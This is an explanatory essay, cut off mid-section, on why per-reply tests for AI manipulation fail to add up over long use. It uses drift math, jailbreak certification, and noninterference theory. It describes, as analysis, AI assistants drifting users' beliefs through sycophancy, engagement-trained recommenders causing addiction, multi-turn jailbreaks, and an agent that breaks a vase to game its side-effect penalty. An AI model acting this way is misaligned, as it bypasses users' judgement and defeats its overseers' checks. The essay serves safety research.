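# How Many Small, Innocuous Influences Can Add Up to Manipulation

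## What does it mean for non-manipulation to fail to compose?

Chatbots and recommendation feeds influence what people believe, want and do. Some of that influence is welcome, such as information or good advice, and some is manipulation, which developers and regulators try to prevent. In many tests for manipulation, a person or another AI model reads one reply at a time and judges whether it is acceptable. But millions of people use these systems, and they use them for months. A system could pass the test on every reply and still, over all that use, influence people in ways the testers meant to rule out.

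Suppose we measure a user's view of a proposed law on a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour), and the user starts at 30. The developer of an AI assistant guarantees that no single reply will move this view by more than 1 point, a change too small for most people to notice in themselves. But the guarantee doesn't limit the total change, so 60 replies that each raise the user's view by 1 point would bring it to 90. The assistant would then have turned an opponent of the law into a firm supporter without breaking the guarantee.

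The guarantee does nothing to prevent this, though this won't necessarily happen. Real replies push in different directions or have no effect, and people forget.

### A working account of manipulation

The example concerns the size of an influence, but a large influence is not necessarily manipulative. Manipulation can workably be defined as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, whereas rational persuasion gives the person reasons to weigh. Google DeepMind (2026) illustrates the difference with two AI models discussing a medical decision, one of which supplies facts that help the patient choose well while the other uses fear to push the patient into a harmful choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly defines manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their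 rational agency".

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the field's definitions of manipulation, which differ over whether it requires intent, covertness or harm. Each requirement has awkward cases: an algorithm may have no intentions in the human sense, a guilt trip is usually obvious to its target, and a manipulative nudge can leave someone better off.

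Nagging is a familiar tactic that tests of single exchanges can miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists continual nagging among the things that people reasonably call manipulation. Asking a friend for a favour once is a request, but asking for the thirtieth time, after twenty-nine refusals, is nagging, even if the words are the same each time. Someone who inspected the thirty messages separately would find thirty polite requests. Whether an influence is manipulative can therefore depend on what came before it, not only on how many small influences add up.

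### Guarantees about parts and guarantees about wholes

A specification states in advance how a system should behave. AI companies now publish long ones. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, introduces a revised public description of the behaviour the company wants, with human agency among its core values. Anthropic says Claude may influence people by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotions where the appeal is accurate and relevant.

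To check a specification, testers usually need a unit smaller than the system's whole effect on the world. The natural unit is the exchange, meaning one message and its reply, or one recommendation and the user's response to it. A per-exchange guarantee is an assurance, by proof or by testing, that each exchange taken alone has a stated property. The 1-point limit and "no reply contains a threat" are both per-exchange guarantees.

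*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a large study from Google DeepMind, shows how far the results of such a check can differ from what happens to people. It reports nine experiments that randomly assigned 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India to different conditions. Participants rated a policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with the model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds, while a comparison group read information cards. Everyone then gave a second rating.

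For the policy conversations, the researchers had an AI judge check the model's replies for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. When the model was told to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it was only given a side to argue for. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did. They did not differ significantly on the policy questions, though the openly manipulative version did better on some measures for investments and supplements. Participants who met appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their view. The share of replies with manipulative cues was therefore a poor guide to how much people changed their minds. The study covered only single conversations, so it doesn't show what happens over months of them.

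A property composes if a whole has it whenever all of its parts do. For example, "contains no spelling mistakes" composes, because if no page of a book has a spelling mistake, neither does the book. "Takes five minutes to read" doesn't compose, because a book whose pages each take five minutes takes longer than that to read.

Computer scientists have proved that safety composes in some cases and fails to compose in others. The central theorem of *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives the simplest failure. Suppose a forbidden goal requires two capabilities, and each of two AI agents has only one. The agents can reach the goal together, although neither can reach it alone, and better design of the individual agents does not remove the problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a related proof that uses agents that are safe with one partner and unsafe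 with another, so no list of approved agents can settle which combinations are safe.

Safety does compose under the right conditions, though. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves this for program modules that respect agreed conditions wherever one module hands control to another. If each module is safe under those conditions, so is the combined program.

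None of these proofs is about persuasion, and a person is not a program module, but the proofs help show what the running example lacks. The modules fit together because each one's guarantee covers the state it leaves for the next. The 1-point limit has no such condition, so the second reply starts wherever the first one left the user, with the full 1-point allowance again.

### Trajectories and baselines

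For a single user, the whole is the trajectory, meaning the full sequence of exchanges between the user and a system, along with the changes in the user along the way. A chat log records only part of this. In the running example, the log would contain 60 questions and 60 replies, but not the number 90 or the newspaper the user read on the third day.

That newspaper matters because people also change their minds without AI. To measure the assistant's contribution, we need a baseline, an account of how the user's views would have developed without it. If friends and the news would have moved the user from 30 to 45 anyway, the assistant is responsible for 45 of the 60 points. Drift is this accumulated distance between where the user is and where they would have been under the baseline.

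Carroll and colleagues reject using the user's starting point as the baseline and treating any large departure from it as suspect, since people change in any case and many changes are good, such as those in a reader whom a news service keeps informed. They discuss attempts to estimate people's "natural shifts" instead, but there is no neutral way to define what it means for the system to be absent. They raise this problem for recommender systems, the software that selects which posts, videos or products each person sees. The alternative to a given feed could be random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all, and each choice gives a different figure for drift. The natural course of events might also make someone more polarised, so a departure from the baseline can be an improvement.

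Experimenters face the same choice. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group cards that favoured one side, as the model did. Their results therefore measure the effect of a conversation compared with slanted reading, which may be quite different from its effect compared with an ordinary week.

### Three ways for a clean test to mislead

The worry that small things add up covers three separate problems.

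The simplest case that can be mistaken for a failure of composition is a rare fault. Suppose one reply in a thousand is plainly manipulative. A tester who samples a hundred replies will probably miss the fault, while a user who reads several thousand will probably encounter it. Non-manipulation has not failed to compose here, because at least one reply was manipulative on its own. A larger or better-designed test of single replies could find it.

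Accumulation in one person is harder to deal with, because even a perfect tester may find every exchange acceptable, as in the shift from 30 to 90. It can happen without anyone planning it. Many AI systems are trained through reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. If the reward is the time people spend on a platform, and the training counts that time over weeks, then gradually changing a user can increase the reward even when no single recommendation would. Carroll and colleagues give the example of addiction, which a recommender system cannot cause in one step but a capable one might cause over many. Legal scholars call this kind of steering, which continuously adapts to each person, "hypernudging".

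Influence can also accumulate across people. The assistant might move each of ten million users 1 point toward supporting the law, just once. Researchers commonly express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely a population varies. If views of the law have an SD of 25 points, this effect is 0.04 SD, and no user would notice it. But if one user in a hundred started just below 50, the shift would move 100,000 people from opposing the law to supporting it, and fewer votes than that could decide a close referendum.

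Anthropic warns that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose its reply as a policy for all of them. That helps with effects across people, but a reply that suits a thousand different users may still be bad for each of them if they receive it sixty times. "Manipulation" may also be the wrong word for a tiny shift in the views of millions of people whose judgement remains intact. The objection may instead be to the power of whoever controls the system, or to everyone coming to think alike.

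### The trajectory neglect thesis

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) introduce the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They argue that being harder to see does not make slow harms less serious, but they do not claim that slow harms are worse than catastrophes.

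Their paper centres on a faulty inference. Testers sample a system's outputs, find no unacceptable reply, and conclude that the system is safe for sustained use, although they have only checked individual replies. Li and colleagues point out that longer test conversations do not fix this if the testers grade only the last answer.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate what the user says. In their example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and contains nothing forbidden. But over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same story, in terms that fit the person better each time, and other explanations become harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility, not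 as evidence that it is common.

They also explain why such a course would be hard to detect. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and show it to others, but has no single answer to show for someone's slow loss of confidence in their friends. Causes are also hard to separate. When a person grows lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be causing the loneliness, the loneliness may be leading them to use the chatbot, or both. And an average over all users can hide a group who fare badly.

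This position paper reports no new experiments. Its claim that safety work underestimates slow harms rests on reasons to expect neglect, not on a measurement of it. The paper likewise presents the parallel with social media as a guide to what researchers should look for. Its criticism of inferring long-run harmlessness from a sample of acceptable replies depends on neither point. The criticism holds even if every chatbot now in use turns out to be harmless over the long run, because the sample would still not have shown this.

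Li and colleagues also insist that repetition is not in itself harmful. Repeated exchanges help people learn a language or get through a difficult month, and advice that never changed anyone's beliefs would be useless. Anyone who alleges harm therefore has to name the adverse outcome and examine how it is connected to the use of the system. A user whose support for the law rose from 30 to 90 because of sixty sound arguments, with the other side's case in full view, has been persuaded, but a user whose support rose just as much because the assistant praised each step towards the law and passed over every doubt has reason to complain. Knowing only that no reply moved the user's view by more than a point is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

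## Why do guarantees for one exchange weaken over many?

In the running example, the assistant never exceeds the 1-point limit, yet the user's view still moves 60 points. Most real guarantees have another weakness, because testing can show that failures are rare but can almost never show that they are impossible.

### Small chances of failure

Suppose each exchange with an assistant has a 0.999 probability of being free of manipulation, and that exchanges are independent, so a failure in one doesn't change the probability of a failure in another. The probability that two exchanges are both clean is then 0.999 × 0.999, and the probability that 1,000 are all clean is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Someone who has three exchanges a day reaches 1,000 in about eleven months, and by then has about a 63% chance of having received at least one manipulative reply.

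In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a more general formula that gives each query its own failure probability pᵢ. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Even 95% confidence that fewer than one exchange in a thousand fails requires about 3,000 test exchanges, drawn at random from real use, with no failures.

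Small improvements in the reliability of single exchanges help a great deal. If each step has a 0.99 probability of success, the chance of a run with no failures falls below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. At 0.999 this takes 693 steps, and at 0.9999 about 6,900. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same point about AI agents, for which a seemingly trivial gain in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks they can finish. But as long as the failure rate stays above some fixed level, however low, a long enough run of independent exchanges will almost certainly include a failure.

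Independence is a strong assumption, since the same topic or the same kind of user may cause repeated failures. Under the union bound, which doesn't assume independence, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of 100 exchanges fails with probability 0.001, the chance of any failure is therefore at most 0.1. For 1,000 exchanges the sum is 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of failure over 1,000 exchanges without assuming independence, a developer would need a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 per exchange.

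The bound is so loose because the same failure rate can affect users differently. If 1,000 users have 1,000 exchanges each, and 1,000 of the million exchanges fail, each user might have exactly one failure, or one user's exchanges might all fail while the other 999 users have no failures. The failure rate per exchange is one in a thousand in both cases, so a test that reports only this rate can't distinguish them.

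Measurements of AI agents also show that multiplying success rates is an unreliable way to predict performance on longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If it succeeded at that rate independently on each part of a task about four times as long, it would complete 33.0% of such tasks, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to errors that persist, though a model that became less reliable as tasks got longer would produce the same gap. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found such a decline within long runs, where average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

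Yet the ten models in *Beyond pass@1* did about as well on very long tasks (52.1% on average) as on long ones (50.5%), although multiplication would predict a further fall. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also reports results both above and below the simple formula's predictions. These studies count mistakes in tasks, not manipulative replies, so they can't show how manipulative replies cluster.

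Even a carefully measured failure rate may change. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives statistical certificates for AI judges that screen another model's output. A certificate holds only while the model, its instructions and the mix of prompts stay as they were at certification. The mix can include long conversations, but it has to match what users actually send. If an assistant gradually changes what its users believe, they will probably ask different questions in the sixth month than in the first, and a failure rate measured on the earlier questions may no longer apply.

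### Drift without any failure

Now suppose that no exchange ever fails, and that the 1-point limit holds every time. How far the user can drift then depends on what happens to the influence of earlier exchanges. Let d(t) be the drift after t exchanges, ε (epsilon) the most that one exchange can add, and λ (lambda) the factor by which existing drift shrinks or grows before the next exchange adds to it. Then

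d(t+1) ≤ λ·d(t) + ε.

If the user starts with no drift, the drift is at most ε after one exchange, λε + ε after two, and λ²ε + λε + ε after three. After n exchanges it is at most

ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹).

This sum equals nε when λ = 1, and ε(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ) otherwise. With ε = 1, as in the running example, it gives the first three rows below. The last row gives a typical distance, not a maximum.

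| | After 10 exchanges | After 30 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9: influence fades | 6.5 | 9.6 | just under 10 |
| λ = 1: influence persists | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| λ = 1.02: influence feeds on itself | 10.9 | 40.6 | 114 |
| λ = 1, each step up or down at random | 3.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

With λ = 0.9, a tenth of the accumulated influence disappears between exchanges, perhaps because the user forgets an argument or hears the other side from a friend. A drift of 10 points would lose 1 point before the next exchange, which could add at most 1 point back. The drift therefore never passes 10 points, however long the user keeps talking.

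With λ = 1 nothing fades, and the user can go from 30 to 90.

With λ = 1.02, the drift grows by 2% between exchanges even if the next reply adds nothing. The 1-point limit allows this because it covers only the direct effect of a reply. The extra growth comes from the user, who, after warming to the law a little, might start to read its supporters and stop listening to its critics. After 60 exchanges, the maximum drift is about 114 points, more than the whole scale, so the guarantee no longer rules out any possible drift.

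These ceilings assume that every reply moves the view in the same direction. If each reply instead moves it 1 point up or down at random, most of the movement cancels out, and the typical (root mean square) distance from the start is the square root of the number of exchanges, or about 8 points after 60 exchanges. But with a slight upward bias, where 60% of replies move the view up and 40% move it down, the average drift after 300 exchanges is 60 points, compared with a typical distance of about 17 points from chance alone. Sycophancy could create such a bias, as could training that rewards time spent on a platform.

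The λ that fits real users has to be measured. Short experiments are badly suited to this because the ceilings for λ = 1 and λ = 1.02 differ by less than a point after 10 exchanges.

People's beliefs also don't change in equal steps. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed the beliefs that people reported after repeated feedback from an AI system. Many reported beliefs did not change, while a smaller number moved strongly towards the feedback. An average change of 1 point could therefore come from nine exchanges with no effect and one that shifts a belief by 10 points. A developer who has measured only the average has not shown that each exchange stays within a 1-point limit.

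Some evidence of fading exists, but for chatbots and not for their users. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used a similar recurrence to study whether models wander from a user's goal during a conversation. At each turn, they compared the model's predictions of the next words with those of GPT-4.1, used as a stand-in for a model that keeps to the goal. The gap settled around a steady level instead of growing. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders of the goal reduced the average gap by 6% to 12%.

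The conversations were short (eight turns in one of the two set-ups), and the three models tested were small or old by current standards. A chatbot also processes its original instructions again at every turn, which may help it return to them, whereas users have no comparable record of what they thought a month ago.

So far, researchers have studied influence that feeds on itself mainly in theory. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models a user choosing between a false view and a true one while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. It measures the user's conviction in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the false view divided by that of the true one, so 0 means undecided. The user's scepticism pulls conviction towards 0, while the chatbot's agreement pushes it away with a strength *a*, equal to how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied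 by how much the user responds to flattery.

For a user with no prior leaning, conviction returns to 0 if *a* is below 2r, where r is the rate at which the user would switch between the two views unaided. But if *a* is above 2r, even the slightest leaning grows until the user strongly favors one of the two views. In the equations, if r = 0.5 and *a* = 2, a user who starts barely above 50% confidence ends up at about 90%.

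The model rests on assumed equations rather than user data, but it shows why a low λ is hard to guarantee. Because *a* is a product, a chatbot that echoes everything has no effect on a user who is immune to flattery, while the same replies may carry another user past the threshold. Testers therefore can't work out λ from the replies alone.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) found a similar threshold for a whole group. In their model, an AI adviser learns from its users' beliefs and the users learn from the adviser. Each user treats the adviser's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what the users told it, so the group counts the same evidence repeatedly. The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by the adviser's trust in them and by their trust in the adviser. When this product was 0.9, the simulated groups approached the true answer,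 but when it was 1.1, every group became confident in a false answer. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 in each direction are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge counteract this effect, and they leave open which effect is stronger in practice.

### The moving reference point

A tester worried about drift might check after every exchange that the user's view is still within 1 point of what it was. If the tester compares each view only with the one just before it, the check can pass at every step from 30 to 90, and on a longer scale it could go on passing forever. This is possible because "within 1 point of" is not transitive. For example, 30 is within 1 point of 31, and 31 of 32, but 30 is not within 1 point of 32. The sorites paradox, in which taking away one grain never seems to stop a heap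 from being a heap, has the same structure.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a related failure in filters for harmful content. Every turn can score below the filter's threshold while the session as a whole becomes unsafe. The paper proposes scoring the session's history instead, including how far its meaning has shifted and how much sensitive information has accumulated.

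AI safety researchers had already faced the choice of reference point when they tried to stop AI agents from doing needless damage during a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared several baselines for measuring an agent's side effects. The most obvious baseline, the state of the world at the start, penalises the agent for changes it did not cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, this penalty led the agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

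Another choice is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This led to a different kind of misbehaviour, in which an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back so that it broke, because it would have broken without the agent.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore favoured a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened without the agent's latest action alone. In its simple form, this baseline misses delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. They fixed this by comparing the projected futures with and without each action.

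The same problems arise when an assistant influences a user. If influence is measured from the user's starting state, the effect of the newspaper the user read on the third day counts against the assistant, which gives it a reason to keep the user away from newspapers. If influence is measured against a world without the assistant, even a well-founded change of mind counts as a deviation, which gives the assistant a reason to undo it. If it is measured only from the previous step, the move from 30 to 90 goes unnoticed. Projecting the future would reveal a reply with a delayed effect, but not sixty replies that each have a lasting effect of 1 point.

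Whether a safeguard counts small effects also matters. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step, so sixty small deviations lower the reward sixty times as much as one. "Privacy budgets", which limit how much repeated queries may reveal about a person, also keep a running total. But a per-step threshold ignores any deviation below it.

### Conditions that every step preserves

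Suppose a heating system could follow one of two rules. The first forbids the temperature to rise by more than 5 degrees in a minute, and the second requires it to stay below 30 degrees. Under the first rule, the room can still become dangerously hot over an afternoon, because small rises add up. The second rule prevents this however long the heating runs, because it limits the temperature itself.

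To prove that a system will always obey a rule of the second kind, computer scientists look for an inductive invariant. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) gives the standard definition, a condition that holds in every initial state and that every possible step preserves. If the condition also excludes all bad states, the system can never reach one. The condition keeps holding however many steps the system takes because, as with the program modules described earlier, each step leaves in place the condition that the next step needs.

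We can test whether "the drift is at most 10 points" is an inductive invariant in the running example. With λ = 0.9, a drift of 10 becomes at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 after the next exchange, so the condition still holds. With λ = 1, the drift can reach 11, and the condition fails. More generally, a ceiling D continues to hold only if λD + ε ≤ D. When λ is below 1, any D of at least ε/(1 − λ) satisfies this, but when λ is 1 or more, no ceiling does as long as each exchange can add the full ε.

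The assistant would then have to behave differently depending on how far the user had already drifted. If influence persists without growing, the assistant could stop pushing near the ceiling. If influence compounds, the assistant would have to push back, because with λ = 1.02 a drift of 10 grows by another 0.2 points on its own. Pushing back means steering the user towards the view that the developer thinks the user would otherwise have held, and many people would object to that as well.

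To enforce a limit on drift, the developer would also need to know the user's current view and the baseline, which a chat log does not record.

### Certifying whole conversations

The most direct attempt to extend single-exchange guarantees to conversations is *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026). It concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden content out of a model. The paper defines a model's k-turn robustness as the probability that the model, starting from a safe state, stays safe in all k turns against the most damaging strategy open to the adversary. The adversary may adapt as the conversation unfolds, but may alter each message only within a fixed limit.

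The simplest way to get a guarantee for many turns is to multiply the guarantees for single turns. Let p be the lowest probability, over all safe states and all permitted messages, that the next turn is safe. The k-turn robustness is then at least pᵏ. This holds even if the turns aren't independent, because p already covers the worst safe state that earlier turns could have produced. But the guarantee weakens quickly. With p = 0.95, it is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50, and a developer who wants at least 0.9 can certify only two turns. Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible in general, because the probability is exactly pᵏ when turns are independent and each is safe with probability p.

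To do better, they need to assume something about how conversations develop. They call one such assumption "safety persistence". Each safe state has a margin, its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A system has safety persistence if, with probability at least β, the next state is safe and keeps at least a fixed share of the current margin. The k-turn robustness is then at least βᵏ. This resembles a probabilistic inductive invariant, because after each successful turn the same assurance applies to the next one.

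Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, every turn that satisfies the persistence condition is also a safe turn, so the true β cannot exceed the true worst-case p. Yet they present βᵏ as an improvement for cases where β is greater than p. Their experiments estimate both numbers from samples. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the estimates were 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, a difference that sampling error could easily produce.

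The condition also allows the margin to shrink at every turn. If each turn may use up a fifth of what remains, only about 11% of the original margin might be left after ten turns, even though every turn met the condition.

The full method also sorts conversation states into clusters and estimates the risk of staying in a cluster separately from the risk of moving between clusters. The researchers tried it on six models, and GPT-4o had the highest certified bounds. The last column below gives the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe throughout, under the stronger of two kinds of attack.

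| Model | Turns | Simple multiplication | Full method | Safe in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 38% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 22% |

The models did better in the tests than the certified bounds guaranteed, as they should if the bounds are valid. But a guarantee of 0.32 over ten turns is weak, and one of 0.02 over twenty turns is almost no guarantee. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are limited evidence about current ones. The decline with length would probably have been steeper if the longer tests had not included extra harmless turns.

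The certificate covers only small changes to the wording of the user's messages, up to five single-character edits in the main experiments. It doesn't cover an adversary who rephrases a request, although the researchers tested some gradual approaches of that kind. A guarantee against manipulation would also have to protect the user from the model, the reverse of what this certificate does. To provide one, developers would need a way to measure a person's state, an agreed boundary between acceptable and manipulated states, and an estimate of how far each reply can move someone towards that boundary. Liu and colleagues measure only the state of the conversation, using a numerical summary of its text. That summary would be identical for two users with the same transcript, even if only one of them had been convinced.

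## Can manipulation be seen by inspecting a single conversation?

Some manipulation is visible in a transcript. If an assistant invents a deadline to hurry a user into a purchase, a reader who knows that no deadline existed can point to the false sentence. But a transcript can't show how much the assistant influenced the user, because it doesn't record what the user would have thought or done without the assistant.

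### Properties that one record can refute

In computer science, a trace is the record of one complete run of a system. A system has a trace property if every trace it can produce is acceptable on its own. "The assistant never states a falsehood" is a trace property, so a single trace containing a falsehood refutes it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. An inspector can check this rule one trace at a time.

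A "hyperproperty" is a property of the whole set of runs that a system can produce. One example is a rule that the average response time over all runs must stay below one second. A system can have a run that takes three seconds and still meet this rule if its other runs are fast enough, so an inspector who sees only that run can't tell whether the system meets it.

*Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) explains that refuting some hyperproperties requires at least two traces. Suppose a user asks an assistant about loans, mentions a recent bereavement, and gets a recommendation for an expensive loan. The recommendation may look reasonable. But if a tester sends the same messages without the bereavement and the assistant reliably recommends a cheaper loan, the two transcripts together show that the advice depends on the user's grief, which neither transcript shows alone.

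Hyperproperties can also fail after a change that looks harmless. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If an update leaves only the third option, the system always reveals the secret, even though the old version could have produced each of its outputs. Similarly, an assistant might sometimes argue for a law and sometimes against it. If an update left only the arguments in favour, the assistant would give only replies that testers had already approved and would keep every trace property of the old version, but it would no longer be balanced.

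### Influence compared with inaction

Influence is a matter of comparing possible runs. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define it this way. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and ξ^θ for the sequence of these states over time. A policy π is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and the inactive policy π_noop always does nothing. A policy influences the person if

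P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

that is, if the probabilities of the various ways the person might develop differ from what they would be under the inactive policy.

Suppose 40% of people like the user in the running example would come to support the law without the assistant, and 70% do so with it. The assistant's policy then influences them. But we can't use the definition to identify which supporters hold their view because of the assistant, since it applies to the policy and not to any one conversation. We also can't tell whether the assistant influenced a user by checking whether their view changed in the log. If friends and the news would otherwise have moved a user from 30 to 45, an assistant that keeps the user at 30 has influenced them, even though their view stays the same throughout the log.

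The definition requires choosing an inactive policy, which is no easier than choosing the baseline discussed earlier. It also sets no minimum size and doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so a successful maths tutor influences a pupil just as a propagandist influences a reader. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then welcomes conspiracy content he would once have rejected. The same equations, they note, can describe a different story in which the influence seems desirable. Even someone who knew both sets of probabilities exactly could therefore conclude only that the system influenced Bob.

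Transcripts still matter because they can show whether the system used reasons or pressure. To find the system's effect on people, researchers have to compare those who used it with similar people who did not, because they can't rerun a person from the same starting point as they can a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues made this comparison by assigning participants at random.

### Two machines that keep a secret until someone connects them

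Computer security has an older idea of the same form. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference for systems that handle both secret and public information. It requires that the public outputs stay the same when all the secret inputs are removed from a run. The definition of influence similarly compares a person's development with how they would have developed without the assistant's actions.

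Goguen and Meseguer considered only deterministic systems, whose inputs fully determine their outputs. When chance plays a part, the secret may affect only how often each output occurs. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) gives the example of two pieces of code that run at the same time. One counts down from a secret number and then sets a public value to 2, while the other sets it to 1. The last value written remains. A larger secret makes the countdown longer, so the final value is more likely to be 2, but either value can occur with any secret. A single run therefore can't reveal that the secret affects the result, just as a single user's change of mind can't show that an assistant affected how likely it was.

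Security researchers have long asked whether systems that each satisfy noninterference still satisfy it when combined. McCullough (1988) took up this question in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. He later co-wrote *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which works through a case in which two secure machines form an insecure whole.

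Machine A receives secret messages and sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable times. It keeps a single count of both. At some point it stops and publicly displays whether the count is odd or even. The display reveals nothing about the messages received, because A may have sent any number of its own. If it reads "odd", A may have received one message and sent none, or received none and sent one. Machine B works the same way, except that it stops when it receives a signal.

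An engineer now connects the machines so that each sends its outgoing messages to the other, and B stops when A stops. Both machines count every message that passes between them. If three messages pass between them and none arrives from outside, both displays read "odd". But if one secret message also reaches A from outside, A counts four and B counts three, so the displays differ. Anyone who sees this knows that at least one secret message has arrived.

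A's own messages hid the number it received only while nobody else was counting A's messages. Once B counts them too, comparing the displays cancels them out.

The leak can also be a change in probabilities. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, analyses another of McCullough's examples, in which two systems process secret messages until someone cancels the work. A system with no messages left to process may display "nothing to cancel". In McLean's version, each system alone works so fast that it displays this half the time, whatever a spy sends it. When the systems are connected in a loop, both display it 25% of the time if the spy sends nothing, but never if the spy floods them with messages, because one of them always has a message left to process. The spy can use this difference to send signals, although neither system leaked anything on its own.

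### Which versions of noninterference compose

The property that fails in the odd-and-even example requires every possible public observation to be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs. Brackin and colleagues trace the failure to the machines' internal state, because a secret message that arrives just before the stop signal changes what the machine will display next. They use a stricter property, restrictiveness, which forbids secret inputs from changing any part of the state that affects later public outputs. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, showed that a system built by connecting restrictive systems is also restrictive.

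Whether the weaker versions compose depends on how the systems are connected. In a chain, the first system sends its output to the second and gets nothing back. With feedback, the second system's output also returns to the first.

| Property | What it requires | Composes in a chain? | Composes with feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible secret activity could accompany any possible public activity | Yes | Yes |
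| Restrictiveness | Secret inputs never change the state behind later public outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Removing all secret activity from a possible run leaves another possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference | Any possible secret inputs could accompany any possible public activity | Yes | Not in general |

The versions that compose have drawbacks. McLean notes that separability suits only systems in which public events cannot affect secret ones, and that noninference still lets added secret inputs influence public outputs. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference composes when there is no feedback, and found a way to connect systems that preserves it even with feedback. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld also show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that the condition several existing program checkers enforce can fail when two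 programs that satisfy it run side by side.

These theorems are about secrets and don't prove anything about persuasion. But a conversation is a feedback loop, since each reply may change the user, and the user's next message changes the next reply. If a tester sends a chatbot a fixed list of messages, its replies can't affect what it is sent next, so the test might miss influence that the chatbot would have on real users.

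### Differential privacy, a comparison that composes

A property can compare possible runs and still compose in a useful way. Differential privacy, a guarantee for statistics based on personal data, is the best-known example. Suppose a hospital answers questions about its patients and adds some random noise to each answer. Let x and x′ be two versions of its database that differ only in one patient's record. Lecture slides from OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, define the answering method M as ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible answers,

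Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T].

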